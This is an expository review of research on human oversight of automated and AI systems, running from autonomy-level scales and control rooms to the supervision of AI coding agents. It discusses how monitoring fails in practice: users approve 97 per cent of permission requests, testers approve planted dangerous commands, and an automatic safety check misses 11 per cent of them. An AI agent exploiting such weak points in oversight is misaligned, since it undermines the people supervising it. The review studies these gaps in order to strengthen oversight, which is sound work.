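By this definition, high autonomy and intensive involvement cannot go together. But Feng and colleagues expect communication to be most frequent and richest at level 2, where the agent does a substantial part of the work. They expect less at level 1, because the user is busy with the research itself and has less to discuss with the agent. This supports the idea that more automation can at first lead to more interaction, although Feng and colleagues are describing how they would design such agents, not how much people communicated with real ones.

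Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability, in effect adding a second scale. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it has to consult the user before every action, while one that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision. They and Shneiderman therefore agree that designers can keep people involved with powerful machines, and disagree mostly about terminology.

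The level alone is a weak indicator of how much influence the user has. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers at level 4 will lose interest and approve actions without thinking, like the clerk with her 400 payments. They also point out that an agent that needs one easy approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

A single scale can also hide differences between systems. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) derives five levels from four kinds of authority. If a system either had or lacked each kind, those five levels would have to cover 16 combinations. Labels cause confusion as well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' levels with an earlier scale by Morris and others. Morris's scale puts "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3, and Feng's reverses them. Morris's labels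 describe the AI's role, while Feng's describe the user's. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the terms "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human oversight" "vexingly ambiguous".

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. An evaluator would first have the agent work alone, then gradually add help until it succeeded. The certified level would depend on the least help the agent needed.

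Their test does not quite match their definition of level 5. Suppose an agent can complete every task alone but has a button that lets the user take over at any time. It would pass the first round and count as level 5, even though they define level 5 as leaving the user nothing but an off-switch. Shneiderman asks how much control the user can have, but the test measures how much help the agent needs. Both the certificates and the test are still proposals.

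### Interventions in AI decisions

Thomas Herrmann returned to his work with Schmidt in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026), posted in July 2026. He uses "intervenability" to mean a system's ability to support the whole range of useful interventions. Their original proposal dealt mainly with continuous processes, such as a car parking itself. Herrmann adds single decisions by AI systems, such as a warehouse program's order for more stock. He distinguishes six levels, from least to most mental effort.

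| Level | What the person does | In a running process | In a single decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | interrupts or rejects | stops a parking car until some children have passed | delays an order until a storm is over |
| 2 | takes over or corrects | drives past roadworks herself | enters special requirements for an emergency |
| 3 | changes data or rules for now | has the car go slower through beautiful scenery | stops certain goods from getting priority |
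| 4 | experiments | raises an alarm threshold to see what happens | avoids a route to see if another is faster |
| 5 | plans ahead | reduces garden watering for some days | delays a type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | considers side effects | delays several appliances until the sun is out | holds an order that other deliveries depend on |

An operator may move between levels while dealing with one problem. In Herrmann's example, an AI system warns that a pump will fail because its pressure is fluctuating. The operator can reject the warning (level 1) or raise the threshold for fluctuations (level 3). She can also check whether the system would still have given earlier, correct warnings with the new threshold (level 4). By then she is doing what Rasmussen called knowledge-based work, and learning how far she can trust the system.

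Herrmann ranks the levels by how much planning they require, and he derived them from a psychological theory of action, not from experiments. The order may not match workload. For example, he puts driving past roadworks three levels below reducing the watering for a week, although the driving takes a person's full attention and the watering decision takes only a moment's thought. The boundaries between levels are also uncertain. He gives the command "slow down" as an example of level 2 but puts reducing speed in a scenic landscape at level 3.

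His comparison with emergency stops is more convincing. Restarting a process after an emergency stop can be slow and expensive, so people avoid the button and let a questionable process continue, or find an unofficial way around it. A temporary intervention gives them another option, because the AI system stays active in the background and can resume by itself, like the truck's brakes after a pause. Herrmann adds that technology is not enough, because many employees will only dare to reject an AI system's result if their organisation backs them.

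Herrmann does not want people to intervene often. He writes that if users had to monitor an AI system closely and correct it routinely, it would be better to reconfigure or replace it. Elsewhere, in *Evolution of interaction-free usage in the wake of AI*, he predicts that use without any interaction will become one of the most common forms of computer use. Experimenting with a system and discussing it with colleagues could still take a lot of time, but he does not estimate how much.

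Herrmann knows of no complete intervention interface, only individual features such as the party mode on a heating system. He considers laboratory tests difficult because interventions are for exceptional problems that nobody can foresee or reproduce systematically. Detjen and colleagues, for example, prompted each voice or gesture command, so they could not test whether participants would have noticed that one was needed.

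## 2020–2026: Control rooms for power grids, railways and air traffic

Herrmann's interventions are exceptions, but in the control rooms of power grids, railways and air traffic, dealing with exceptions is much of the job.

On a power grid, automatic equipment does whatever is too fast for people. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of balancing loads within milliseconds. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), by Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French grid company RTE, describes the operators' work as mostly studying, planning and choosing. Operators look for lines that could overload, fit maintenance outages into the schedule and simulate remedies before choosing one. They can reroute power by changing how lines connect, alter what power stations produce, use batteries or cut consumption by a few per cent. Several operators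 act on the same interconnected grid at once, so they also have to coordinate.

Railway operators reschedule and reroute trains after delays or disruptions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Swiss railways' Rail Control System, which monitors traffic in real time and offers routing options. In air traffic, planners start balancing flights against controllers' workload up to seven days ahead. On the day, controllers keep aircraft apart and coordinate with neighbouring sectors. Air traffic control still depends mostly on people, so it can't show what happens to controllers once a machine does most of their job.

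Grid operators are getting busier, partly because of automation. Marot and colleagues also blame the variable output of wind and solar power and a grid that runs closer to its limits because companies build new lines slowly. New tools can add work too. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction*, give the example of software that warns air traffic controllers of future conflicts but adds a window to watch without replacing any of the earlier displays.

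### Six levels of cognitive control

Lundberg and Johansson's framework, in the 2021 volume of *Cognition, Technology & Work*, describes episodes in which people and automated systems control something together, and sorts what they do into six levels. The examples here come mostly from a later paper on Swedish air traffic control, Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*.

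| Level | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | what kind of situation this is | two aircraft are in conflict |
| 5. Effects | goals | an aircraft should reach a place by a certain time |
| 4. Values | measures and priorities | safety comes before efficiency |
| 3. Generic | reusable plans and procedures | how to accept an aircraft from another sector |
| 2. Implementation | a plan fitted to this case | a route for one particular aircraft |
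| 1. Physical | objects and single actions | an aircraft's position, or a radio call |

The levels of driving went from movement up to destination. This scheme adds a level for recognising the situation, placed above goals because the situation determines which goals matter. An operator who tells an automated system that a flight is an emergency transport gives it level 6 information, and the system may then need different priorities and routes.

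For each episode, Lundberg and Johansson mark when someone receives information, makes a decision or acts, and at which level. They draw these points on six parallel lines and call the drawing a Score. A decision and the action that follows can be at different levels. For example, an operator may decide that safety should take priority (level 4) but have only a lever that changes one object's speed (level 1), so she has to work out how moving the lever will affect safety.

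One of their two episodes comes from a design concept for managing drones over a city:

| Step | Who | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | automation | shows congestion on a heat map | 4 |
| 2 | operator | decides whether there is too much | 4 |
| 3 | operator | sets a limit | 4 |
| 4 | automation | refuses take-off to some drones | 3 to 1 |
| 5 | operator | checks the effect on the heat map | 4 |
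| 6 | operator | reviews refused flights one by one and overrules some | 1 |

Up to step 5, the operator has little to do. Suppose 300 drones request take-off in an hour and the automation refuses 60 to stay within the limit she set with one input. If she then reviews each refusal for 30 seconds, she is busy for half an hour, but she has returned to the lowest level of control. Lundberg and Johansson describe this step as a shift towards manual control.

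The other episode is a landing clearance in a simulated control tower with little automation. The controller reads the aircraft's position and call sign on the radar, checks the wind and scans the runway. All this information is at level 1, but she has to decide whether the runway is clear (level 2), whether the wind suits the plan (level 3) and whether the aircraft is ready to land (level 6). With so little automation, she has to infer the general situation from details. A heat map already shows the general situation, and an operator who doubts it has to find out which details it came from. More automation therefore replaces one kind of mental work with another, though an operator who trusts the map can skip the second kind.

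The framework can describe such differences but does not measure workload. When Lundberg and Johansson published it, they had not yet used it in a completed design project or tested how hard it was to apply. The system in the drone episode was a prototype, so the episode shows only how operators could work.

### One list of tasks for grid operators

Grid control rooms have accumulated applications, each with its own alarms, and some operators now watch dozens of screens. They have to work out for themselves which alarms belong together and which matter most. Marot and colleagues propose an assistant that combines the information into one ranked list of tasks, which they call "hypervision". Each task would show the problem, its priority, the time left, what led to it and which actions might help. Operators could create tasks, reorder them and pass them to colleagues.

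If the wind forecast was uncertain, an operator could ask the assistant to show only regional totals for now, and it would return to finer detail as the forecast improved. The assistant would ask for clarification when her request was unclear and interrupt less when she was busy. After she acted, it would report how the grid had changed, because operators often get little feedback on their decisions.

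Marot and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of such decisions with an operator who starts monitoring two areas at 7:00. Forecasts show a possible incident in area 2 around 8:30. Only one preventive action is available, and she has a couple of minutes to decide whether to start it. Another incident could overload lines in area 1 around 9:00, but there she has three corrective actions available. Area 2 looks more urgent, but its forecast may be wrong, and acting there could make area 1 less secure. In area 1 she may do better to wait, because a simulation at 8:00 could show that the problem has disappeared.

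If the preventive action costs C and would avoid a loss of L, and the probability of the incident is p, acting is worthwhile on average when

p × L > C

With invented figures of €20,000 for the cost of acting and €500,000 for the loss, she should act if the probability of the loss is above 4 per cent. If the forecast were 5 per cent when it should have been 3, she would act when she should not. The formula also leaves out the effect on area 1. The assistant could supply the numbers, but somebody has to judge how far to trust them.

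Marot and colleagues expect decisions to become more numerous and more interdependent, and they want operators to use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility as they do now. Operators would then spend less time sorting alarms and more time deciding, which is close to intensive interaction at a higher level. But the paper is a proposal and includes no trial. The assistant would also influence decisions by ranking the tasks, since an operator may never look at a problem near the bottom of the list. Partly for this reason, Marot and colleagues want operators to be able to reorder the list.

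### The 2025 framework and GridOptions

Marot is also one of the researchers behind the 2025 framework for AI in critical infrastructure. Leyli-abadi and colleagues include the single interface in it and describe three ways of dividing the work:

- In "AI-assisted full human control", the machine gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions, but the operator carries out every action.
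- In "joint human-AI decision-making", both can observe, decide and act, so they have to keep each other informed about who is doing what.
- In "full AI-based control", the operator combines simple automatic functions to achieve a result and ideally never needs to intervene in them.

The joint arrangement probably needs the most communication, much as Feng and colleagues expected of their "collaborator" level. Under full AI-based control, the operator has less to do but must be able to intervene in the finest detail if the system fails. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and the framework requires a solution to it but does not provide one.

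Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply their framework to GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid control room. The tool suggests ways to prevent lines from overloading in the next 24 hours. It offers the operator several plans with their advantages and disadvantages, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject. Some plans may be safer and others simpler to carry out. Comparing them takes longer than approving a single recommendation, but it leaves the choice of plan to the operator.

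GridOptions uses only the first arrangement, with the operator in full control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would like operators to be able to enter their own plans and compare them with the machine's, and they suggest that the tool prompt operators to say whether its recommendations fit what they know. Both additions would increase interaction to help people learn. The analysis compares features and reports no measurements of operators, so it cannot show whether they would have time for this. GridOptions also has a separate interface, so for now it adds to the tools that hypervision is meant to replace.

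### Swedish controllers try an assistant

Lundberg and colleagues tested a digital assistant with air traffic controllers in 2025. Sweden expects more traffic and a shortage of staff. Two participants tried two versions in a simulator while others watched and commented, and the group then designed a third version. The two most experienced participants had worked in air traffic control for 25 and 35 years.

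The first version coordinated a route with a neighbouring sector. It used a variant of the four-step design described in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*. In that design, the automation detects that it needs help, determines whether, when and how to present the problem, gets the person's response and carries out the solution. The timing adapts to the situation, but the level of detail stays the same so that people know what to expect. Participants considered this version workable, though it showed them too much about traffic in the other sector.

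Participants had more doubts about the second version, which offered to take over one aircraft and resolve its conflicts with three others. They did not know how the assistant would respond if one of the other pilots requested a new route. They also worried about losing skills if the assistant handled most situations and returned the difficult ones to them. In both versions the assistant took a default action if the controller did not respond in time, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

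The participants' own design was more modest. A flight from Norway to Poland may have to wait up to 30 minutes before it can turn onto a direct route that avoids a restricted area. The controller tells the assistant to watch for the route to become available. When it does, she takes about ten seconds to check it for conflicts herself. She deals with the assistant twice instead of repeatedly checking whether the flight can turn.

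Suppose she would otherwise have checked for five seconds every two minutes. She would have spent 75 seconds per flight, compared with 15 if giving the instruction also takes five seconds. Here automation reduces interaction, as people usually assume. She could spend the saved minute on other flights, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite projected traffic growth of 2 per cent a year, or about 22 per cent in ten years. But nobody measured workload at the workshop, and a few people who help design a tool may like it more than their colleagues would.

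### Advice that resembles the controller's own

*Solution space path planning* (2026) says that few decision tools are in use because controllers' acceptance of them is limited. It explains that the tools are often hard to understand or don't fit the way controllers think and work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) says that mathematically optimised routes can also look erratic to controllers and be hard to explain to pilots by radio. Several experiments have therefore tested whether controllers prefer advice that resembles their own solutions.

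The European MUFASA project had found that controllers differed widely in how they resolved conflicts. According to Leonardo Times, the project team created the machine's advice from each controller's past solutions instead of trying to build an AI that reasoned like a person. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports an experiment in which 16 professional controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster when it resembled their own solutions.

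Some air traffic controllers rejected their own earlier solutions when they believed a machine had produced them. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran simulations with 14 controllers to examine three possible reasons. Controllers may not solve the same conflict the same way every time, they may be biased against advice from a machine, or the display may affect how they see the solution. If controllers are inconsistent, a system that copies a controller's earlier solution may not match what she would do today.

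In a later experiment, *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), nine trainees also accepted similar advice more often. The difference was about as large as in earlier studies but was not statistically significant, and nine people are too few to settle the matter.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* that the larger MAHALO project tested 35 working controllers in two countries. It combined three kinds of advice (based on the individual controller, the group's average or an optimised solution) with three kinds of display. Whether advice resembles a controller's own solution is separate from whether the controller understands it. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls an AI "confusing" if it does the right thing for unknown reasons, and "peculiar" if it does something strange for reasons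 the controller understands.

Controllers' acceptance of advice is weak evidence that they stay in control. The controllers in the 2013 experiment may have responded faster because familiar advice is easier to check, or because they checked it less. An experiment could test which explanation is right by occasionally giving advice that looks familiar but is wrong. As with the phone camera's focus, advice that always matches the controller's own choice does not reduce her control as long as she would notice a mistake.

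These experiments also provide little evidence about workload under higher automation. MAHALO measured workload, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, but it varied the advice and the display, so its ratings cannot show how workload changes when the machine takes over more of the job. Britannia's comparison of two airliners changed the degree of automation, but its pilots did not have to keep other aircraft apart. The gap extends beyond air traffic. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research and found that it relied mostly on subjective measures, such as users' trust and attitudes.

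### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) leave routine or very fast operations to the machine and propose three roles for people in other operations. The last column here follows from their definitions of these roles.

| Role | Proposed use | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | restoring service after a failure, other high-consequence decisions | the action does not happen |
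| Supervising | predictive maintenance, steady operation | the action goes ahead |
| Setting goals and limits | crises and disaster recovery | the machine continues within the existing limits |

One control room may need all three roles at once. The paper argues for matching the role to the risk and the time available, but it does not test how well people perform in each role.

Suppose an assistant recommends the preventive action for the possible incident in area 2, and the operator has two minutes to approve it. She needs to know whether the forecast is reliable and how the action would affect area 1. If she takes 40 seconds to notice the message, 60 to run a simulation and ten to respond, she finishes with ten seconds to spare. A 30-second phone call would make her too late, and the only remedy would be lost. She could avoid this by approving without a simulation, but then her approval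 would no longer be a real check. Giving her the task at 7:00 instead of just before the deadline would help more than a better approval button.

As a supervisor, she has the same two minutes, but the machine will act unless she stops it. After the same phone call, an action she might have rejected goes ahead. She also needs to know what the automation is about to do, and to keep watching it for longer than most people can. Sharma and Pursiainen call the supervisor "passive" and warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overload operators.

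If she sets limits instead, she could instruct the machine the day before to act whenever the probability of an incident exceeds 4 per cent. That removes the two-minute deadline, but she has to understand every situation the rule might apply to. If the loss would really be €1 million, the threshold should be 2 per cent, and the machine will wrongly do nothing whenever the forecast is between 2 and 4 per cent. She can correct the rule only if someone tells her about those cases, so she needs time afterwards as well as beforehand.

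Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this role for unexpected crises because the trade-offs can be political and ethical. That is a good reason to keep such decisions with people, but limits set in advance are least likely to fit an event nobody foresaw. The operator may then have to change the limits under stress, which Sharma and Pursiainen point out narrows people's attention and worsens their judgement.

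All three roles require knowledge that people acquire partly by doing the work. Marot and colleagues write that an operator can need months of manual studies to learn a different system. Experienced operators have little time to teach newcomers, according to *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026). The paper proposes an AI assistant that lets trainees explore simulations without first mastering each program. That could speed up learning, but trainees also need practice judging results that the assistant gets wrong. Marot and colleagues want operators to keep solving some problems by hand, which would keep them busier than the automation requires.

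## 2025–2026: Supervising AI coding agents

Many software developers have started to hand over the main part of their job to AI coding agents, whereas air traffic controllers still do most of theirs themselves. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that can read a project's files, change them and run commands. A developer describes a feature in ordinary language and the agent writes the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 31 per cent of developers used AI agents in 2025. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, the share was 59 per cent.

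An agent works in a loop. It reads the instructions and the relevant code, takes a step such as editing a file or running a test, reads the result and chooses the next step. It stops when it has finished, when it has a question or when someone interrupts it. A developer can influence the work at several points:

| Point of entry | What the developer can determine there |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | rules for every task in the project |
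| Task description | the goal, the limits and what counts as finished |
| Plan | the approach, before the agent changes anything |
| Permission request | whether one action, such as a command, goes ahead |
| Question from the agent | a choice that the instructions left open |
| Interruption | a change of direction, or a stop |
| Review | whether to accept the result, correct it or throw it away |

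These inputs are at very different levels of control. A standing instruction may affect hundreds of later tasks, while a permission usually covers a single command.

### From five roles to seven stages

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. One developer fixed bugs with orders in a trading system, and another moved a blog to a different database. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. Park and colleagues used the diagrams and recordings to turn Sheridan's five roles (planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning) into seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

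The first round of teaching is now part of planning. SUPERMAN's operator had to translate her plan into recorded positions and commands, but a coding agent can act on a plan written in plain language. Teaching now means correcting the agent after a review, though the developer can instead make a manual fix by changing the code herself.

Sheridan's monitoring stage split into three. Developers monitor when they read the agent's reasoning and watch its changes as it works. They wait when they leave the agent running and do something else. They review the result when the agent has finished, and the participants considered this a separate job from watching.

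The learning stage became an optional step of updating assets, which are files that the agent reads in later tasks. Recording a lesson in these files saves the developer from repeating a correction, but it doesn't necessarily help her predict what the agent will do. Better prediction was the purpose of learning in Sheridan's scheme.

How busy people stay depends mostly on what they do during the waiting stage, so developers using the same agent can be fully occupied or have time to spare. One participant used the wait to plan the next task and start another agent, while a second did other work or watched YouTube.

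Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams, which may have made the diagrams resemble it. The participants also had to think aloud while a researcher watched, so they may have monitored their agents more closely than they would have alone.

### One task through the loops

Suppose a developer wants to add a "delete my account" button to a website. The times in this example are invented.

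| Stage | What happens | Her time | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | She writes down the goal and limits. The agent asks whether to keep old invoices, and she says yes. | 12 min | |
| Monitor | She watches the first changes. | 3 min | |
| Wait | She plans another task. | | 10 min |
| Monitor | She looks back, sees the agent rewriting the login system and stops it. | 1 min | |
| Plan | She adds that the login system must stay as it is. | 2 min | |
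| Wait | The agent starts again. | | 15 min |
| Review | All tests pass, but a deleted test account still gets the newsletter. | 12 min | |
| Teach | She tells the agent about the newsletter. | 1 min | |
| Wait | The agent corrects the code. | | 5 min |
| Review | The newsletter stops, but the button has a spelling mistake. | 5 min | |
| Manual fix | She corrects the spelling herself. | 1 min | |
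| Review | She checks the page once more. | 1 min | |
| Update assets | She adds a rule about newsletters to the agent's instructions. | 2 min | |

The agent does nearly all of the programming, but she is still busy for 40 of the task's 70 minutes, or 57 per cent. She spends 14 minutes planning, 18 reviewing and only one writing code.

She could use the 30 minutes of waiting to supervise a second agent, but not two more. The fan-out formula gives 70 / 40, or 1.75 tasks like this one. With a second task, she is also less likely to look back just as the first agent starts on the login system. If she doesn't notice until the review, she has more code to check and undo.

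To see whether other developers had similar experiences, Park and colleagues analysed 102 discussion threads on Reddit from May to August 2026. In the first 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. About a third concerned review (366), followed by updating assets (230) and planning (204). Only 73 were about monitoring and 40 about manual fixes. These counts may not reflect how developers spend their time, because watching an agent gives them less to write about than a review that went wrong. But they fit the example, in which most of the work comes before and after the agent runs.

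### Why developers step in

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where all three researchers work. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning with it, monitoring it and reviewing the result. The first two happen before the agent writes any code, so developers do more than react to its mistakes.

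Some developers also found the agent's code hard to review and took the shortcut of treating passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Tests check only what somebody thought to test, so they could miss the newsletter problem in the example. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose frequent users, most with at least seven years of programming experience, and expect less experienced people to find oversight harder.

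Wu and colleagues surveyed a broader group of 203 developers in August and September 2026. They received 583 submissions and removed 380 that were incomplete, duplicate, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable. Of the 203 developers, 57 per cent watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

The developers' reasons for intervening were mostly about goals and plans. Sixty-five per cent said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54 per cent because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51 per cent because it changed more than they had asked for. Only about a third said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command or modify a file it should have left alone. This is good evidence that supervision has moved to a higher level, though the percentages don't measure how often developers intervened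 for each reason.

The autonomy agents were given depended more on the developer than on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities only 2 per cent. An agent's capability therefore does not by itself determine how much people interact with it. The researchers had first asked about autonomy using the five user roles from Feng and colleagues' scale, but people in the pilot study found the roles hard to interpret.

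### Approvals and interruptions in Anthropic's logs

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, but Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, can count what its users do. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action by default.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

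Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In a hypothetical session of 20 turns, each with ten actions that need permission, a new user who approves every action makes 200 approvals and, on average, one interruption. An experienced user with automatic approval makes no approvals and, on average, 1.8 interruptions. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but makes 99 per cent fewer approvals and interruptions combined.

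The experienced users are an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who disliked working this way had probably stopped long before then. Anthropic also says that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the rise in interruptions. The staff figures follow a company over time, and the others compare customers with different amounts of experience. They also use different units. If interventions and interruptions are the same thing, then

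interventions per session = turns per session × share of turns interrupted

If an agent gets more done in each turn, a session needs fewer turns, so people can interrupt a larger share of them and still interrupt less often per session. Interrupting 5 per cent of turns in a 108-turn session comes to 5.4 interruptions, while interrupting 9 per cent in a 37-turn session comes to 3.3.

People can also intervene less per session but more overall if they run more sessions. Someone who goes from five sessions a day to ten would make 33 interventions a day instead of 27. At these rates, total interventions rise whenever the number of sessions grows by more than about 64 per cent.

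The logs also don't show whether developers are paying attention. A developer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who reads nothing. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users monitor actively, which is plausible, but they might also interrupt more because they give their agents harder tasks, on which the agents make more mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude classified the reasons, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the sessions by hand.

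Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). Delegating more complex tasks can therefore lead to more interaction, some of it about plans.

However, in Anthropic's data from other companies' software, Claude estimated that 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. A long task can involve more questions than a short one even if a person is involved in a smaller share of its actions.

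### Permission requests and plans

By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that users were not really checking many permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 3 per cent of the commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent. Rejecting a plan may simply be a normal step in improving it. But the difference between the approval rates for commands and plans suggests that developers contribute more when they respond to plans. Going by these rates alone, the answer to a permission request has an entropy of about 0.19 bits, and the answer to a plan has about 0.96 bits, five times as much.

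Anthropic automated the more predictable decision, whether to approve each action, as expected from de Winter and Dodou's account of engineers. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans for individuals and small teams ran by default in "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or risky. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

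Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, who knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

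The testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers at work may do better. People who got through more than 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. Still, these problems can't easily explain such a large gap between the testers and the program. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that automatic checking is better than constant requests but pointed out that it missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

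Wu and colleagues' survey also suggests that permission requests are a poor check. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The share among the others was 67 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Those who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70 against 43 per cent). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

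Removing permission requests therefore eliminates much of a developer's measurable interaction with the agent, but it may reduce her influence only slightly as long as she still reads plans and results. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when a change to important systems could do serious damage.

### More output and more work

Agents have sped up writing code more than checking it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, and that the company sees this as an example of Amdahl's law. The law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job:

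speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that got faster, and s is how many times faster that part became. Suppose a change to a program takes a developer six hours to write and two to check. With an agent, the developer replaces the six hours of writing with half an hour of planning and giving instructions, so p is 0.75 and s is 12. The whole job becomes 3.2 times as fast. Even if the planning and instructions took no time, the two hours of checking would limit the speedup to four times.

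What this does to the developer's week depends on how many changes her employer wants:

| | Changes per week | Hours spent checking | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| With an agent, same output | 5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| With an agent, same hours | 16 | 32 | 40 |
| With an agent, four times the output | 20 | 40 | 50 |

People can therefore produce more while working a shorter, unchanged or longer week. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study by Sarkar in which organisations using another company's agent completed 26 per cent more. Neither figure measures working hours, and auto mode users may also have been more productive to begin with.

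In a report on about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic says people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. That is half a normal working week, but the average doesn't separate time spent paying attention from time spent waiting, or show whether those hours replaced other programming or added to it.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent of developers said agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. The activities most often rated this way were understanding code they had not written (59 per cent), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58 per cent) and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57 per cent).

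Work can be more tiring per hour and still be lighter overall. A developer whose week falls from 40 hours to 12.5 has less to do, even if most of what remains is difficult checking. If her employer fills the free time with more code changes to review, she has 32 hours of that checking instead of 10. One respondent said moving from writing code to reviewing it changed how fatigue felt over a long week. Developers who found supervision more demanding tended to report less satisfaction and more self-doubt. These correlations are modest and come from a single survey, so they cannot establish which came first.

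People's own estimates may also be wrong. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had sped them up, although they had taken 19 per cent longer. The tools dated from early 2025, so that figure is probably out of date, but the mismatch is still a reason to be cautious about the 83 per cent.

The amount of review may not keep growing with output either, because people can check the code less carefully. In the survey, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These reviewers are still busy, but they have lost some control over the program.

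### Whether the work moves up or shrinks

Anthropic published new figures on its own research and development in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the level below, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. The two levels together account for more than 90 per cent of the work, so at least 64 per cent is still at the lower one. None of the work measured is fully autonomous.

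If these ratings are right, the most common arrangement at Anthropic in August combined a lot of automation with close human direction, and the fastest-growing arrangement needed less direction. The ratings come from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work.

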